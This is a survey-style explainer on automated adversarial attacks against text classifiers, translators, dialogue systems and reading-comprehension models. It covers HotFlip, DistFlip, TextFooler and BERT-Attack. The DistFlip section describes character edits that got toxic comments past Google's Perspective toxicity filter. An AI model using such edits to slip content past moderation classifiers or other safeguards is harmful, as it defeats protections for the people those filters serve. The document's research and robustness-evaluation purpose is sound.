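# Automated adversarial attacks on text classifiers, machine translation, dialogue systems and reading comprehension

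## Attacks on text systems: background and basic terms

An adversarial attack on a text system is a procedure, usually a computer program, that alters text or writes new text to make the system fail. The targets include spam filters, news classifiers, machine translators, chatbots and programs that answer questions about a passage. Spammers were already evading email filters this way in the early 2000s. In 2017 and 2018 researchers began to automate attacks on neural networks, the layered statistical models that had by then become standard for most language tasks. Some of these researchers were concerned with security, while others wanted to know whether a system with a high test score had learned anything about language or only word patterns that happen to work on most test questions. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Examples in NLP* (Singh, 2019) gives debugging as another use.

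### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a model fail while the correct answer stays known. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical case. A news item described the Soweto township marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism", and a neural network labelled it World news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter, so that "mood" became "mooP", switched the label to Science and Technology with 95% confidence, though a human reader would still call the item World news.

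In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) treat the attacker as a function that takes a test example (a passage, a question and an answer) and returns a new one. The new example must be valid, meaning that a person would judge its answer correct for its question and passage. It must also be close, in some sense, to the original. Validity matters more, because a surprising output proves nothing if the right output is unknown.

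How close an adversarial example must be to the original input depends on the purpose of the attack. Researchers who study images tend to include closeness in the definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, leave closeness out and count any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, go further and call it a misconception that the change must be as small as possible. Tiny changes are right for measuring how sensitive a model is, but they argue that a real attacker will change the input as much as the situation allows and aim for the most confident error. A spammer, for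 instance, needs an email that passes the filter and still sells the product, and has no other reason to limit the edits.

A trigger input makes a model produce, or give high probability to, an output that the attacker chose in advance. Some searches for trigger inputs do not require the input to stay close to an existing text, so they can start from arbitrary words and end in gibberish. The output is still clearly a failure if no input should produce it, as with an insult.

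### Why text is harder to attack than images

A digital image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why these small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed. Neural networks are not linear like this model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work.

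To find the right direction for each nudge, the attacker needs the loss and its gradient. The loss, written *J*(*x*, *y*), measures how badly a model does on an input *x* whose correct output is *y*. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up, for example with the one-step rule of Goodfellow and colleagues:

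$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Text also has to be converted to numbers before a network can process it. A one-hot vector represents a letter with a 1 in that letter's position and 0s elsewhere. Suppose the alphabet has only four letters: a, c, r and t. Then a is (1, 0, 0, 0), c is (0, 1, 0, 0), r is (0, 0, 1, 0) and t is (0, 0, 0, 1), and the word "cat" consists of the vectors for c, a and t, in that order. If the gradient at the first letter is (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1), a step of size 0.1 along its signs turns the c into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). This vector doesn't match any letter, so it can't be typed as text.

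An attacker can only replace one whole character with another, such as c with r. This is called a flip. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses the gradient to estimate which flip would raise the loss most. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a flip is a large one. But testing every combination of flips soon becomes impractical, since a text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single flips and about 95 million pairs.

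The other difficulty is that a small edit to text can change its meaning. The flip from c to r turned "cat" into "rat". Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", a sentiment classifier should change its output, so the attack has not exposed an error. Invisible changes to a photograph don't have this problem. The natural equivalent in language would be a paraphrase, but Jia and Liang judged automatic paraphrasing too unreliable in 2017, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

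Singh describes the tradeoffs of each size of edit. A changed character is easy for a reader to miss but tends to produce a non-word. A changed word is always a real word, but it may break the grammar or the sense. New phrases and sentences can look the most natural, but there are far more of them to search through and their quality is hard to guarantee.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

The "mooP" example shows over-sensitivity, where the model's output changes although the meaning of the input does not. Almost all image attacks are of this type. Language models of the period also had the opposite weakness, over-stability, which is a failure to respond to a difference in meaning that should matter. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) illustrates it with a customer who says "I want some coffee" and then "I don't want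 some coffee". A system that promises to bring coffee both times is over-stable.

Niu and Bansal call edits of the first type Should-Not-Change and edits of the second type Should-Change, according to whether the reply should change. For a Should-Change edit, it is enough to know that the old reply is now wrong, even if the exact correct reply is unknown. Nobody can say exactly how a machine should respond to a customer who declines coffee, for example, so they accept any suitably different response, even "Sorry, I cannot help with that."

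Over-stability can also occur when the correct answer does not change. Jia and Liang add a distractor to a passage, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, a sentence about where someone called Tadakatsu moved in 1881 is irrelevant. A model that takes its answer from that sentence has treated two different statements as if they meant the same thing.

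### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack, such as HotFlip, uses the model's parameters, usually through gradients. A black-box attack can query the model and see its outputs but not its parameters. Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, is a black-box attack that runs the model on a handful of candidate distractor sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Some black-box attacks need more than the answer itself. Jia and Liang's AddAny, for example, needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and it can use thousands of queries on a single example.

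A model-independent attack changes the input without using the model. For example, AddOneSent, a variant of AddSent, picks one of the candidate sentences at random. Random typing errors are another example. When such an attack works on many systems, they probably share the same weakness.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, Huq and Pervin (2020) classify spelling noise as a black-box attack, although adding it requires no queries. Biggio and Roli include a gray-box category for an attacker who knows the type of model but not its parameters, and who trains a substitute model to develop attacks on. Such an attacker relies on transfer, which occurs when an attack built for one model also works against another. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge, since anyone who knows what a system is for can guess a good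 deal about its training data.

White-box attacks are mainly useful as a worst-case test, though they may look unrealistic because companies often keep their models' parameters secret. The test depends on how well the attack searches for adversarial inputs, so a model that withstands one white-box attack may fail against a better one.

### The systems and their scores

A text classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a news topic or a positive or negative verdict on a film. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly. For attacks on classifiers, researchers often report the success rate instead, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its stated goal. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In one experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a success only if the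 classifier gave the wrong label with at least a set level of confidence. A success rate means little without both the goal and the budget, which is the largest number or share of changes the attack may make. A larger budget makes success easier.

A machine translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. The usual score is BLEU, which compares the output with a human reference translation. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares by a geometric mean. A penalty applies to outputs that are too short. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, but the calculation also works for one sentence. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system produces "the cat sat on a mat". The shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and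 BLEU comes to about 54 out of 100. One wrong article lowers the score by almost half, and a good translation in different words could score even lower. A fall in BLEU under attack therefore shows that the output matches the reference less closely, but not how badly a reader would be misled. For that reason, some researchers give translation attacks a narrower goal, such as making a certain word disappear, and report a success rate.

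Reading comprehension systems receive a passage and a question. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, with its 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the answer is always a stretch of words from the paragraph. Exact matching would be harsh on a system that returned one word too many, so the customary score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap. Precision *P* is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, recall *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains, and

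$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "quarterback John Elway", then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual 100-point scale. Researchers then average the F1 scores over all the questions.

Dialogue generators, which write replies to a user's messages, are the hardest to score because many different replies can be good. One of the datasets Niu and Bansal used contains a million technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. An automatic procedure extracts technical verbs (such as "install") and nouns (such as "root") from the model's reply and from the reply a person actually gave, and F1 measures the overlap. Even without an attack, the two models they tested scored only about 6 out of 100 on verbs and under 4 on nouns. A drop of half a point is therefore a larger loss than it seems, but it is also weaker evidence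 than a drop of 40 points on SQuAD. The success rate is again the natural measure for trigger inputs.

### From spam filters to neural networks

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first systematic account of such attacks. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their emails and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Each fix to the filters led to new tricks, and the paper models this contest as a game. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and other features, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total back under the threshold, and gives up if those changes would cost more than getting through is worth. Both players know everything about each other, including the filter's weights, so this would now be called a white-box attack.

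Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, found that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks, and wants to stay close to an ideal sales pitch. They proved that if the filter adds up weights for the presence or absence of words, and every changed word counts the same, the attacker needs only a manageable number of queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Dialogue researchers later used the phrase "adversarial learning" for a training method.

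In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much test queries help an attacker against two filters they had trained on messages from Hotmail users. Without feedback, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. With test queries, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried that.

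These filters were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study of malicious PDF files that seemed to confirm this. Its most aggressive attack fooled a nonlinear classifier on only 0.025% of the files, but that attack was suited to linear classifiers. In the same year, Biggio and other colleagues used the gradient of the nonlinear classifier itself to evade it, and they evaded neural networks too.

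While studying what image networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes invisible to the eye could make a network misclassify a picture. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Some also transferred between networks. Images of digits altered to fool one small network fooled a second one 20% of the time, and images altered to fool the second fooled the first 7% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither.

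Attacks on text followed a few years later. Huq and Pervin credit Nicolas Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial examples for text, in 2016, though the word replacements preserved neither meaning nor grammar. In 2017 Jia and Liang avoided that problem by leaving the original passage intact and adding a sentence to it. At about the same time, Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk used ordinary misspellings to cause errors in translation systems, and in 2018 Niu and Bansal studied attacks on dialogue systems. Most of this work relied on rules, random noise or repeated queries, but Ebrahimi and colleagues returned to using gradients, which they had to adapt to letters.

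## HotFlip: choosing character changes by gradient

HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. It runs the model once and computes one gradient to estimate how much each possible character flip would raise the loss, so an attacker can rank thousands of flips without trying them.

### Estimating the effect of one flip

The network receives a text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 as 200 one-hot vectors with 70 entries each, or 14,000 numbers in all. Flipping one character from *a* to *b* changes only two of these numbers, the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the flip as a vector *v* with −1 at the entry for *a*, +1 at the entry for *b* and 0 everywhere else. Adding *v* to the text *x* always gives another text that someone could type.

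For a small change, the rise in the loss is roughly the dot product of the gradient and the change. In other words, each gradient entry is multiplied by the matching entry of *v*, and the products are summed. Since *v* has only two entries that are not zero, only two terms remain:

$$J(x+v,\,y) - J(x,\,y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

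Here *x*ᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ is the entry for character *b* at position *i*. The estimated effect of a flip is the gradient entry for the new character minus the gradient entry for the old one.

Even a character that does not occur in the text has a gradient entry. A network starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each character or word in its input. A lookup has no derivative, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole table of embeddings gives the same result, and multiplication does have a derivative. The gradient entry for *b* is the rate at which the loss would grow if the 0 for *b* rose slightly.

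In the news item about Soweto, for example, the flip from "mood" to "mooP" changed the label. The gradient values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Flip in "mood" | Entry for old character | Entry for new character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fourth letter, d to P | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| fourth letter, d to n | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| first letter, m to P | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

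The letter P has its highest entry at the first position, but the m already there has nearly as high an entry, so that flip gains little. Replacing the d is the best choice. The classifier originally gave the correct label, World, a probability of 57%, a loss of 0.56, so these values predict a loss of about 2.1 after the flip. The real flip left World with at most 5%, a loss of at least 3.0. An estimate like this would be far from the true loss, but the attack only needs estimates that rank good flips near the top.

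### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip also inserts and deletes characters, treating each insertion or deletion as a series of flips. Each word has a fixed number of slots, with padding after its last letter. Inserting an exclamation mark to turn "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips, because the fourth slot changes from t to the exclamation mark and the fifth from padding to t. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" shifts the rest left and takes seven flips, as l becomes o, o becomes w, and so on until the final d becomes padding. HotFlip adds up the estimates for the individual flips to get the estimate for the whole edit.

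An edit with more flips can have a larger sum simply because it has more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each sum by the length of the edit's vector. The vector for *N* flips has 2*N* entries of +1 or −1, so its length is √(2*N*). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single flip has an estimate of 1.5 and the seven-flip deletion has a total of 2.8. Dividing by √2 and √14 gives scores of 1.06 and 0.75, so the single flip ranks higher.

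This correction seems to matter little. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) applied the method to translation systems and tried two ways of normalising, by this length and by the sum of the absolute entries, but neither had much impact.

### Combining several changes

One flip is often not enough, and the five best flips according to a single gradient may not work well together, because each flip changes the gradient for the next. The simplest solution is a greedy search, which makes the best flip, recomputes the gradient on the altered text, and repeats. HotFlip's stronger version uses beam search, which keeps the *b* most promising altered texts at each step instead of one. It can therefore find a better combination of flips even when the first flip looks second-best on its own.

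To compare sequences of changes, the beam search adds up their estimates, each taken from the text as it stood just before that change. If a sequence has *k* changes with vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, its score is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1},\,y)\cdot v_t$$

Here *x*ₜ₋₁ is the text with the first *t* − 1 changes already made, so the sum starts from the unaltered text.

At each step, each text in the beam needs one forward pass (a run of the model) and one backward pass (the gradient calculation). With a beam of 10 and five changes, the attack needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Measuring the exact loss for every possible flip would instead take a forward pass for each character of the alphabet, at each position, in each text in the beam, at each step. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, this is 10 × 5 × 200 × 70, or 700,000 forward passes. The true number is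 a little lower, because flipping a character to itself needs no test and the first step starts from a single text, but the gradient still cuts the number of passes by a factor of several thousand.

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found a better way to rank the beam than summing the estimates for every change. They added the true loss of the text as altered so far to the estimate for the next change only. Running the model on the altered text already gives its true loss, so the estimates for earlier changes are no longer needed.

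### The experiment on AG's News

AG's News has 120,000 short news items for training and 7,600 for testing, divided equally among four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a CharCNN-LSTM classifier. Its first part slides 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, over the text and produces one vector per word. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of what it has read, then processes these vectors, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. On AG's News, this classifier beat a much deeper network that held the best results on some other benchmarks.

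The attack used a beam of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, because swapping one real word for another is more likely to change the meaning. This rule permits "mooP" but not "moon". It apparently did not catch every such swap, since one of the published edits turns "ships" into "hips".

They ran the attack on a tenth of the test set and varied how confident the classifier had to be in its wrong answer for the attack to count as a success. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, the beam search succeeded more than 90% of the time. The greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a text of 200, so one-letter successes are not typical. Besides "mooP", the published examples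 include a story about the British politician Gordon Brown, in which changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the label from World at 75% to Business at 94%. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues built a black-box attacker that replaces characters at random and queries the classifier. It can use any character in the alphabet, which makes it stronger than one that imitates typing errors by substituting neighbouring keys. It still succeeded much less often than HotFlip.

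Random changes are a weak baseline, however, and an attacker who can only query the model can do far better. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that uses no gradients. It puts a space at every possible position in turn, keeps the 20 positions where this raises the loss most, and tries every character there. Against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, Charmer succeeded on 98.51% of the AG's News items with an average of 3.68 edits. Against Llama 2-Chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters, used here as a classifier, a faster version succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of three other datasets.

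These classifiers differ from the CharCNN-LSTM, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two attacks. But they suggest that the main benefit of using the gradient is less computation. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, Charmer needs about 1,800 queries per edit, while HotFlip with a beam of 10 needs about 20 passes.

### Whether people can still read the altered text

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether altered items still belonged to their original classes. They chose 600 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each class, and altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers then labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

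The drop of 1.78 points is good evidence that the edits rarely hide what an item is about. Readers could still notice the edits, since a capital P at the end of "mood" is easy to see. The test also doesn't show that people classify news better than the network, because the items were selected so that the network classified every clean one correctly and every edited one incorrectly.

### Why one letter can move a word so far

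Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the cause of this brittleness in the vectors the classifier computes for words. For an altered word, they listed the words with the most similar vectors. In their published examples, the original word is not among the five nearest.

| Original | Altered | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
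| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

Their explanation compares this with a word-level model, which has a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol. "Loral" therefore carries no information, but the model cannot mistake it for "moral". A character-level model computes a vector for any string, so the vector space is densely filled and a small shift is enough to bring one word's vector close to another's.

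This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues picked because the original word had dropped out of the list. They did not report how often this happens, or whether the edits that move a word furthest are the ones that fool the classifier.

Later work also casts doubt on the idea that reading characters is what makes a model fragile. Most current language models read tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a single wrong letter can make the tokenizer split a word into quite different pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced 10% of the characters at random. CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the three models that read tokens kept between 49% and 55%. Random noise is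 much milder than an attack that searches for the worst flip, so this result does not refute the explanation of Ebrahimi and colleagues, but it does show that character models are not always the more fragile ones.

Character changes also reduce some models' accuracy much more than others'. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character in school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%.

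### How accurate the estimate is

In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much accuracy the estimate loses because a flip is not a small change. For every sentence in a German test set, they made the flip in each word with the largest estimated rise in loss and compared that estimate with the true rise. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.61. The estimates also varied less than the true values, as expected from a straight-line approximation to a curved function.

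They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. But the test compared totals for whole sentences with a flip in every word. Both totals probably grow with sentence length, which would raise the correlation. The attack instead has to rank the possible flips within one text.

Later tests come closer to that task, though they use tokens instead of letters. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues note, HotFlip's letter gradients work only for models that read characters. In a model that reads tokens, the same calculation can rank replacements for a whole token. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested this on a search system that matches queries to passages. The top-ranked token was the best replacement 9% of the time, and the top ten included the best replacement 58% of the time. These rates are far better than chance, given tens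 of thousands of tokens to choose from, but the first choice alone is unreliable.

Cardoso and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for inputs that strongly activate chosen features in Google's Gemma 2 model. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top.

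These results suggest using the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They attacked up to 30% of the tokens in a text, at random positions. The average loss was 3.92 on clean text and 8.52 with random tokens. Taking only the gradient's first choice at each position raised it to 8.91, hardly more than random tokens did. A shortlist of 50 raised it to 11.03 in the main experiment, and a shortlist of 100 raised it to 11.65 in a separate test. Chan and colleagues did not try the best of 50 random tokens, so part of the gain may come from running the model on many candidates rather than from the gradient.

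Because the estimate can miss successful flips, a failed HotFlip attack does not prove that a model is safe. Verification instead proves that no edit within a given limit can change the label. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional classifiers for which such proofs are fast. On AG's News, they proved that the label stays correct under any single character insertion, deletion or replacement for 38.80% of the items, and under any two for 13.93%. A classifier's true robustness lies between the share of items proven safe and the share still classified correctly under the best known attack.

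### DistFlip: imitating the attack without gradients

HotFlip starts from nothing on each new text, even if it has already attacked thousands of similar ones, and it needs the model's parameters every time. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a second network, DistFlip, to predict the flips that HotFlip would choose. Their target was the detection of toxic comments, and they built the attack in three steps:

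1. They trained a classifier of their own, the source model, on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, about a tenth of them toxic.
2. They ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set until the source model's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Every flip along the way became a training example, which pairs the text before the flip with the position and the new character. If HotFlip turned "die" into "dke", for instance, the example would pair "die" with position 2 and the letter k.
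3. They trained DistFlip on 46,000 to 64,000 of these examples. It reads the characters in both directions and outputs a probability for each position and, at the chosen position, for each of 96 replacement characters.

DistFlip then needs only one forward pass of its own per flip, which took about 12 milliseconds on the graphics card Gil and colleagues used, and no gradient from the model under attack. They trained three versions. One learned from HotFlip with a beam of 5 and another from HotFlip with a beam of 10. The third, DistFlip+, learned from HotFlip+, a slower search that uses the gradient to discard weak candidates and runs the source model on the rest. The table gives the average number of flips each attack needed to change the source model's label. The middle column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated swear words and need many flips.

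| Attack | Flips, all comments | Flips, without repeated swearing | Time per attack (DistFlip+ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position and character | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| Position with most attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 | not given |
| HotFlip, beam 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
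| DistFlip, from beam 5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
| DistFlip, from beam 10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed less than a tenth as many flips as random changes. The attention attack, which picks the position the source model weights most, did even worse than random changes, so choosing a good position helps little without a good replacement. DistFlip+ came close to HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10 and was 19 to 39 times faster. These times exclude running HotFlip+ on the training comments and training the imitator, so DistFlip+ saves time overall only for someone who attacks many texts.

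Gil and colleagues then tested the attack on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity using a model that is not public. They used DistFlip+ to edit 136 toxic comments until their own source model no longer classified them as toxic, which took an average of five flips per comment. They sent only the finished texts to Perspective, so any success depended on the edits transferring from the source model.

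The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. Perspective's label changed for 42% of the comments, from "toxic" to either "uncertain" (a score between 0.3 and 0.7) or "non-toxic". Some scores fell much further. For example, with another version of DistFlip, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered a comment's score from 0.93 to 0.22.

People were much harder to mislead. Annotators judged 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments to be toxic, and 87.6% of comments that DistFlip had edited.

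## From word substitutions to triggers that work on any input

Readers can usually see past a wrong letter, but a different word may give a sentence a different meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints when they tried HotFlip on a classifier that reads whole words. Their target was a convolutional network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. HotFlip ranked replacements with the same gradient estimate as for characters, but each replacement had to meet three conditions:

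1. The embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8. This measure compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way.
2. Both words are the same part of speech.
3. The old word is not a stop-word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and the new word is not just another form of the old one, such as "films" for "film".

Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the test sentences the network had labelled correctly. In one, a reviewer calls *Enigma* a good name for an unapproachable film. Changing "good" to "terrific" fools the network, though the praise is only for the title. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

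### Finding substitutions with queries alone

Two later attacks found far more. Both are black-box attacks that need the probability the classifier gives to each label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the first, TextFooler, which works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the classifier. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct label. If a review scores 0.95 for "positive" and 0.60 without the word "delightful", that word has an importance of 0.35. If the deletion changes the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts too.
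2. Take the most important word that is not a stop-word and collect the 50 words with the most similar embeddings. These embeddings come from a set designed to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the result with the previous version, using a network that turns a whole sentence into a vector. Discard candidates that make the two vectors too different.
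4. Query the classifier with the rest. If any candidates change the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise make the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

The ranking in the first step matters a great deal. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the same share of words chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%.

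*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept this plan but took the substitutes from BERT itself. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so it can give a probability for every word at each position in a sentence. BERT-ATTACK ranks the words by blanking them out instead of deleting them. It then runs BERT on the complete sentence and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. The sentence is left complete at this stage because, if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment classifiers, the method also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT's predictions do not separate them from synonyms.

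They compared the two attacks on versions of BERT trained for each task. Yelp consists of business reviews and IMDB of film reviews.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries per text (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
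| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

These results look far more alarming than HotFlip's 2%, but the attacks could also change many more words. A news item in this test has 43 words on average, so TextFooler changed about nine of them. The altered texts did not transfer well to another model. When Jin and colleagues gave a convolutional network the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, it still classified 84.1% correctly.

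### Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mix of original and altered film reviews, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated the versions as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. Some alterations clearly failed, such as one that changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money".

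Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that people may call two texts similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". For half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike", so a classifier that then labels the review negative may well be right.

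Morris and colleagues used further ratings to find similarity thresholds that match human judgement, and settled on 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error. They list TextFooler's original word threshold as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. The table shows the results when Morris and colleagues attacked BERT under both sets of rules. MR contains single sentences from film reviews. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

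| Dataset | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, strict rules | Meaning preserved, original rules (1–5) | Meaning preserved, strict rules (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, success rates rose again to between 53% and 87%. Some attacks that met the strict rules made only very slight changes. In one, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

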